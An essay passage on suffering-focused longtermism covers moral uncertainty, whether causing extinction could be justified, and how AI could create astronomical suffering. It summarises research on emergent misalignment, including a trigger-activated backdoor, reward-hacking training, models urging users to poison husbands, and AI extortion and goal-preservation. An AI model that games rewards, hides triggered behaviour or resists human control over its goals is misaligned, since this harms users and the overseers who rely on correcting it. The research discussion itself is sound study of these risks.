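In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord offer a more mathematical reason to side with totalism under uncertainty. They treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each moral theory, we multiply how much better or worse it rates an option by our credence in the theory, then add the results.

In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. The present generation can reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The future would contain 70 trillion people, so under totalism the reduction is worth 700 million lives. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives. A person-affecting view that ignores future people counts only that loss. Totalism therefore favours the sacrifice 99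 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it, and a credence of about 1% in totalism is enough to justify it. In a similar example about colonising 100,000 planets, the ratio is about 100 million to one.

This works because the rival view has only a limited amount at stake, however many people might live in the future. Greaves and Ord explain that a rival view could avoid this result only if the strength of its case against preventing extinction grew without limit as the future population grew. They doubt that any plausible view meets this condition. But they test no theories that give priority to suffering, and DiGiovanni points out that such theories can easily meet it. If a fixed share of future people will be miserable, doubling the population doubles the amount of misery.

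The size of the population then cancels out. Take Gloor's future with 99 happy people for every miserable one, and suppose the misery is as intense as the happiness. Under totalism, this future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 units per person. Under a view on which misery counts 1,000 times as much as happiness, it is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. If these units are comparable, someone with only 10% credence in the second view and 90% in totalism should think this future worse than extinction.

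However, this calculation assumes that the two views agree on how good a happy life is. Suppose they agree instead on how bad a miserable life is. The second view then counts happiness at a thousandth of its usual value and rates the future at about −0.009 units per person. Reaching the same verdict now takes a credence of 99% in the second view. Greaves and Ord discuss several ways to put moral theories on a common scale and stay neutral between them, though they calculate the ratios above by starting from values that the theories share. Here the theories could share either value, and the required credence depends heavily on which one they share. Totalism may still win, but the size of the future alone does not guarantee it.

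### Would it be better to cause extinction?

If survival can be expected to increase suffering, a suffering-focused view might seem to recommend ending humanity. Its leading proponents firmly reject this.

Tomasik argues that opponents of space colonisation would almost certainly fail to stop it, and that they could achieve more by accepting it in return for stronger safeguards against suffering. If fighting had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering, for example, and compromise had a 20% chance of preventing half, compromise would prevent ten times as much in expectation. Compromise would also be beneficial if colonisation turned out to reduce suffering. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends moral tolerance, democracy and stronger global institutions, so that groups with different values do not have to fight until one takes everything.

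The reasoning comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* applies it to fans of rival text editors at a fair. Someone who betrays the other camp this year must face them again next year. In tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the most successful strategies never betrayed first.

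Most people already care about preventing suffering, and Tomasik fears that hostile tactics could provoke a backlash that makes "suffering reducer" a term of abuse, much as the Unabomber damaged the reputation of other critics of technology. DiGiovanni adds that attempts to cause extinction might instead cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors in a more violent world. He and Gloor also argue from moral uncertainty that someone who might be wrong about the value of happy lives should not destroy what most other people value.

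Most of these reasons are strategic. Tomasik even allows suffering reducers to stop cooperating temporarily if supporters of colonisation refuse to take their concerns seriously. Fear of failure or backlash and moral uncertainty would not restrain someone who was certain of success and had no moral doubts.

Gloor also argues on principle that morality includes respect for people's life goals as well as concern for their suffering, and that extinction would destroy nearly everyone's goals. Suffering-focused views that recognise a right to life allow a similar reply. But if reducing suffering is our only duty, neither reply is available, and I think the objection succeeds. Totalism has a related problem, since in its simplest form it implies that killing everyone would be right if a sufficiently happier population took their place.

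### An answer from the ethics of risk

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, asks when we may expose others to danger, rather than trying to minimise total suffering. A risk is harder to justify if the harm would be extreme, if the people exposed have not consented, or if someone else gets the benefit. It is especially hard to justify for the sake of a pure benefit, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. For example, we may drive a little less cautiously than usual, slightly endangering pedestrians, to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

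Settling space to create happy people does badly on all these tests. The people who would suffer if it went wrong cannot consent, and they would not benefit if it went well, because different people would then exist.

Knutsson holds that we should treat involuntary extinction roughly like any other involuntary mass death. On this view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the end of the species is not a separate moral concern. This gives us a non-strategic reason not to cause extinction, because doing so would impose an extreme harm on billions of people without their consent.

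He also thinks that, when trying to prevent extinction, we should generally choose measures that reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least do not increase it, such as preventing great wars. He suggests that a group acts selfishly if it secures its own survival by exposing future beings to terrible harm.

This restriction is harder to defend than his case against settling space for the sake of happiness. Stopping a deadly pandemic saves people from dying, so it is not a pure benefit. Any suffering that resulted in a distant galaxy would depend on the choices of many later generations, and few of us would blame a vaccine researcher for those choices. Knutsson leaves open how great the danger to future beings would have to be to outweigh the lives of people we could save now.

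## Why AI becomes the main concern

Extinction by pandemic or nuclear war would leave no humans to spread suffering through space, but an AI that replaced humanity could settle other star systems itself. So even someone who gives no weight to happy lives has to care what goals such an AI would have.

This is why Lukas Gloor, who finds work against other extinction risks unpromising, makes an exception for AI. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds two reasons to start now. People alive today may be able to shape the first superhuman systems. Such a system would also have reason to keep its goals fixed, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. If nobody could interfere with it, its initial goals might determine what happens in a galaxy for billions of years.

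### How AI could cause suffering

An AI could cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing other goals. For a large project, it might create enormous numbers of subordinate programs to do research, run factories and supervise robots. Some of these programs might be "sentient subroutines" that can suffer, particularly if something like pain is an efficient way to learn. An AI with no concern for suffering would create them even if they were only slightly useful. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, since slaveholders mostly wanted labour and didn't care about the suffering it involved.

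Philosophers disagree about whether software can feel anything. Gloor argues that even a 5% chance matters a great deal, because there could be so many digital minds. It is also unclear how hard it would be to design digital workers that do the same job without suffering. If it is easy, even a slightly compassionate civilisation would probably do it. An indifferent AI might create happy programs by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this, but argues that we value only a narrow range of experiences highly, while many more arrangements of matter would amount to serious suffering.

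An AI might also run the kind of detailed evolutionary simulation that Tomasik fears scientists could create. If it expected to meet aliens, for example, it might use the simulation to predict how they would behave. Removing the simulated animals' pain would take effort and might make the predictions less accurate.

AI systems with different goals might also fight or threaten each other. If one system cares about suffering, a rival could demand its resources by threatening to create suffering, even if the rival doesn't value suffering itself. Both sides would usually prefer a deal, but the rival might still carry out its threat, just as humans fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a peaceful settlement would.

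Finally, people might use obedient AI to do terrible things. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur alongside psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so cruel people may be unusually good at gaining power. Many people who aren't sadists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. People could also cause suffering through indifference. Gloor worries that they will lock in an AI's definition of suffering too early and leave out insect-like digital minds or the characters in virtual reality games. Humans like creating lifelike beings, so they might create more of these neglected minds than an AI with arbitrary goals would.

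### Why alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its designers or users intend. If those people care about suffering, an aligned AI could run fewer and cruder simulations and use robots that are slightly less efficient but do not suffer. Gloor thinks successful alignment could prevent most of the suffering in a future that AI controls.

An AI can be misaligned without causing mass suffering, for example if it is peaceful and builds nothing sentient. An aligned AI might still cause mass suffering if it serves a sadist or shares its makers' indifference to suffering. Others might also try to extort it by threatening to torture minds, since that threat only works on an agent that cares about them.

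Attempts at alignment could also end in a near miss, a particularly bad failure in which an AI's goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces great suffering. By contrast, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not value minds for their own sake. Brian Tomasik gives two examples of near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering.

In the first, which he calls SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error makes it minimise what it should maximise, so it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. This is a toy example, but small errors do sometimes reverse an instruction. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a phishing email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. OpenAI once meant to train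 a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.

In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI slightly misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The average mind suffers much less than in SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering.

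Tomasik uses a calculation to show why near misses are so troubling for people who want to reduce suffering. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, giving an AI concern for suffering can remove at most that millionth. A sign flip, which would make the AI maximize suffering, would create a million times the default amount. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, giving the AI this concern does more harm than good in expectation. Someone who only wanted to create happiness would have much less to fear from a flip, because the universe contains so little happiness to lose.

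The figure of one millionth is a guess, and Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. The calculation also leaves out all the errors that would make an AI's concern for suffering weaker or stranger without reversing it. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who might research these problems, but he is less sure that anyone should try to build it into an AI.

His near-miss argument does not show that alignment research is harmful overall. Near-miss risk would be roughly zero with no alignment research, because nobody would have aimed AI at human values, and zero with perfect research. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. A paperclip maximiser could also be worse than many near misses, since it would simulate animals in agony if that helped it make paperclips.

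Whether alignment work reduces suffering overall depends on how often near misses happen and how bad they are. Suppose a misaligned AI would cause 100 units of suffering, an aligned one 10 and a near miss 10,000. Replacing a misaligned AI with an aligned one would prevent 90 units, while replacing it with a near miss would add 9,900. One near miss for every 110 successes would cancel out the benefit.

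Gloor judges that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering-focused views when researchers pay no particular attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them. The more careful approach, called worst-case AI safety, favours systems that let people correct them, so that there is time to notice mistakes. It also favours building AI with limited aims, such as preventing an arms race, before trying to give a system a complete set of human values. Tomasik similarly thinks that someone worried about near misses can do more by promoting research on how to avoid them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research in general.

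### What the Center on Long-Term Risk works on

In 2016, the center's writing on AI emphasised indifferent systems whose workers and simulations might suffer, though it also mentioned extortion. By 2024, Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* focused mainly on suffering that AI systems create deliberately during conflicts, and proposed measuring the traits that make this more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* puts more emphasis on spite, sadism and a desire to punish, including outside conflict. It focuses less on measuring these traits than on understanding how they arise and how to steer them.

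The center says it made the changes partly because it wants findings that would be useful in many scenarios, since no single path to catastrophe stands out and nobody can study the future systems that might cause one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* also explain that many technical measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so the center wanted to build expertise and form working relationships with them. By July 2026, the center had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

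A persona, in this sense, is a set of traits that tend to go together in the text a model learns from, so training a model to show one of the traits may bring out the others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which is listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. A later version in *Nature* reports such responses in up to 50% of cases.

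The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. In another experiment, the models misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem.

Less sinister training data can have similar effects. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating the grading system on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after being trained to express unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture.

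These results weaken one argument that AI systems are unlikely to be malicious, namely that almost all possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. Language models do not get their goals at random. They learn about cruelty from human writing, and apparently minor training can make them express it. However, the models trained on insecure code sometimes behaved well, and a chatbot that gives vicious answers is very different from a powerful system with a lasting goal of causing pain.

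Daniel Tan and colleagues tested a possible remedy in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). During training, they added an instruction that asked for an unwanted trait, then left the instruction out when they used the model. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction told the model to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to change the model's general behaviour.

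The method also reduced emergent misalignment, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Anthropic found it effective against misalignment caused by cheating on tasks. But prompts similar to the instruction can still bring back the unwanted trait. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem in 2026 by mixing in known-safe examples that did not include the instruction. The center has also studied whether training AI on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss makes it spiteful, but had not published the results when the review came out.

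The center's work on conflict has changed less. It concerns "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same. Neither can back down, so they fight. They could instead agree in advance to simulate the war and accept the result. Each would make the same demands as before, and they would not have to agree on what is fair. (The simulation would, of course, have to contain nobody who could suffer.)

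A surrogate goal instead gives rivals something harmless to threaten. Suppose an AI wants to prevent suffering, and its designers make its successor care slightly more about protecting some worthless metal discs. A rival would then do better to threaten the discs than to threaten torture. If negotiations failed, the rival would destroy some discs.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt such methods without any help, but he worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Making conflict less harmful might also encourage an AI to demand more, so others may refuse to take part unless they can verify that it won't. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have shown that agents that can read each other's code would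 choose to take part under certain assumptions about their beliefs. He wants to find out whether weaker assumptions would be enough.

The center is now testing whether language models recommend commitments that would rule out these methods, but it says its capacity for this work is very limited. In August 2025, its research director, Mia Taylor, left after deciding she could do more good working on other longtermist priorities.

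### Are the worst outcomes too unlikely?

Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. DiGiovanni says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, since a future in which 1% of a vast population suffers may count as an s-risk but is far from the worst possible.

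As Vinding argues, many improbable routes to disaster can add up to a sizeable risk. However, several of these routes depend on digital minds being able to suffer. Someone who gives that only a 5% chance cannot put the combined chance of the disasters that require it above 5%, however many there are. A 5% chance of astronomical suffering would still be extremely important.

A low probability of s-risks is also a weaker objection to working on them if a little work could lower it further. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only part of the alignment problem. Making an AI less spiteful, for example, may be easier than making it share our values. He also points out that few people work on s-risks, so some of the best opportunities may still be open. But these are reasons to work on s-risks only if we can tell which actions reduce them.

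### Can anyone tell what would help?

Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political predictions were close to chance in accuracy after five years. Kruus concludes that if we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than donating to some global health charities. This uncertainty supports suffering-focused doubts about prioritizing extinction prevention, but it also counts against confident claims about how to reduce suffering in the far future.

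One reply is that we only need to predict which persistent state the world will soon enter, not everything that happens afterwards. We would still have to know which kinds of AI lead to less suffering, and alignment research shows how hard it can be to tell.

DiGiovanni now presses a more radical objection, even though he leads the center's work on safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues roughly as follows:

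1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an ideal reasoner who could weigh all the consequences would expect it to do more good.
2. If we understand the consequences too crudely, we have no such reason.
3. We do understand them that crudely, partly because there are important possibilities nobody has thought of.

It follows that impartial concern for everyone's welfare never gives us reason to prefer one action to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide us.

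DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because we have no reason to think they balance exactly. Suppose reasonable estimates of a project's effect range from 50 units of harm to 100 units of benefit, and nothing tells us how much weight to give each estimate. Picking the midpoint would be arbitrary. The project also isn't exactly as good as doing nothing. If it were, one extra unit of benefit would make it better than doing nothing, but the estimates would still range from 49 units of harm to 101 of benefit, so we still couldn't say it was better.

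The history of suffering-focused longtermism somewhat supports his third premise. Preventing nuclear war, aligning AI and spreading concern for suffering all look clearly good until someone points out how they might increase suffering. There may well be more such considerations to find.

Critics object that we never understand all the consequences of everyday choices either, yet we are not clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life we understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success. He thinks we become clueless when comparing our options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test seems reasonable, but it is hard to say exactly which decisions fail it. We might be able to assess a project to make language models less sadistic even if we cannot forecast the next billion years.

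If the objection succeeds, it may favour helping those who suffer now. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues explore the idea that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. For example, we can be fairly confident that better conditions on a farm will help its hens, even if we have no idea how this will affect distant galaxies. The paper concludes that the approach favours near-term work over longtermism. The approach's main weakness is that it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

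### Research, broad measures and common ground

One response is to do more research before acting, and to leave future people better placed to act on what they learn. The center has a programme on "strategic readiness", which studies when a measure against s-risks would be safe to use and how it might backfire. This approach makes sense if we can answer the important questions in time. It would help less if early AI systems settled the outcome first, or if every answer gave us another reason to change plans.

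Magnus Vinding is more optimistic about acting under uncertainty. He argues that we can identify good strategies in games, business and politics without predicting the outcome. Ajantaival (2025) similarly argues in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* that we can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a person would otherwise get, because lack of exercise makes many diseases more likely. In the same way, we could try to reduce risk factors such as fanaticism, escalating conflict and cruelty among powerful people. He suggests keeping all of them fairly low instead of eliminating one, since the worst outcomes probably require several at once.

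We know that exercise is healthy because researchers have followed many people and recorded who became ill. We have no such data on civilisations settling space, so we have to judge the risk factors from human history and our understanding of how they work. Some are more convincing than others. It is hard to see how giving sadists less power would increase suffering. Promoting concern for all sentient beings is less certain to help. It could protect animals and digital minds, but if an AI reversed our values, it would also give the AI more kinds of beings to torment.

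Ajantaival also recommends measures that people with many different moral views can support, such as cooperation on new technologies and better decision-making in institutions. Broad support makes these measures easier to carry out and protects against being wrong about ethics, but it does not show whether they will reduce suffering in a million years. Many of them would also help people and animals alive today, so there is a good case for them even if we are clueless about their effects on the far future.
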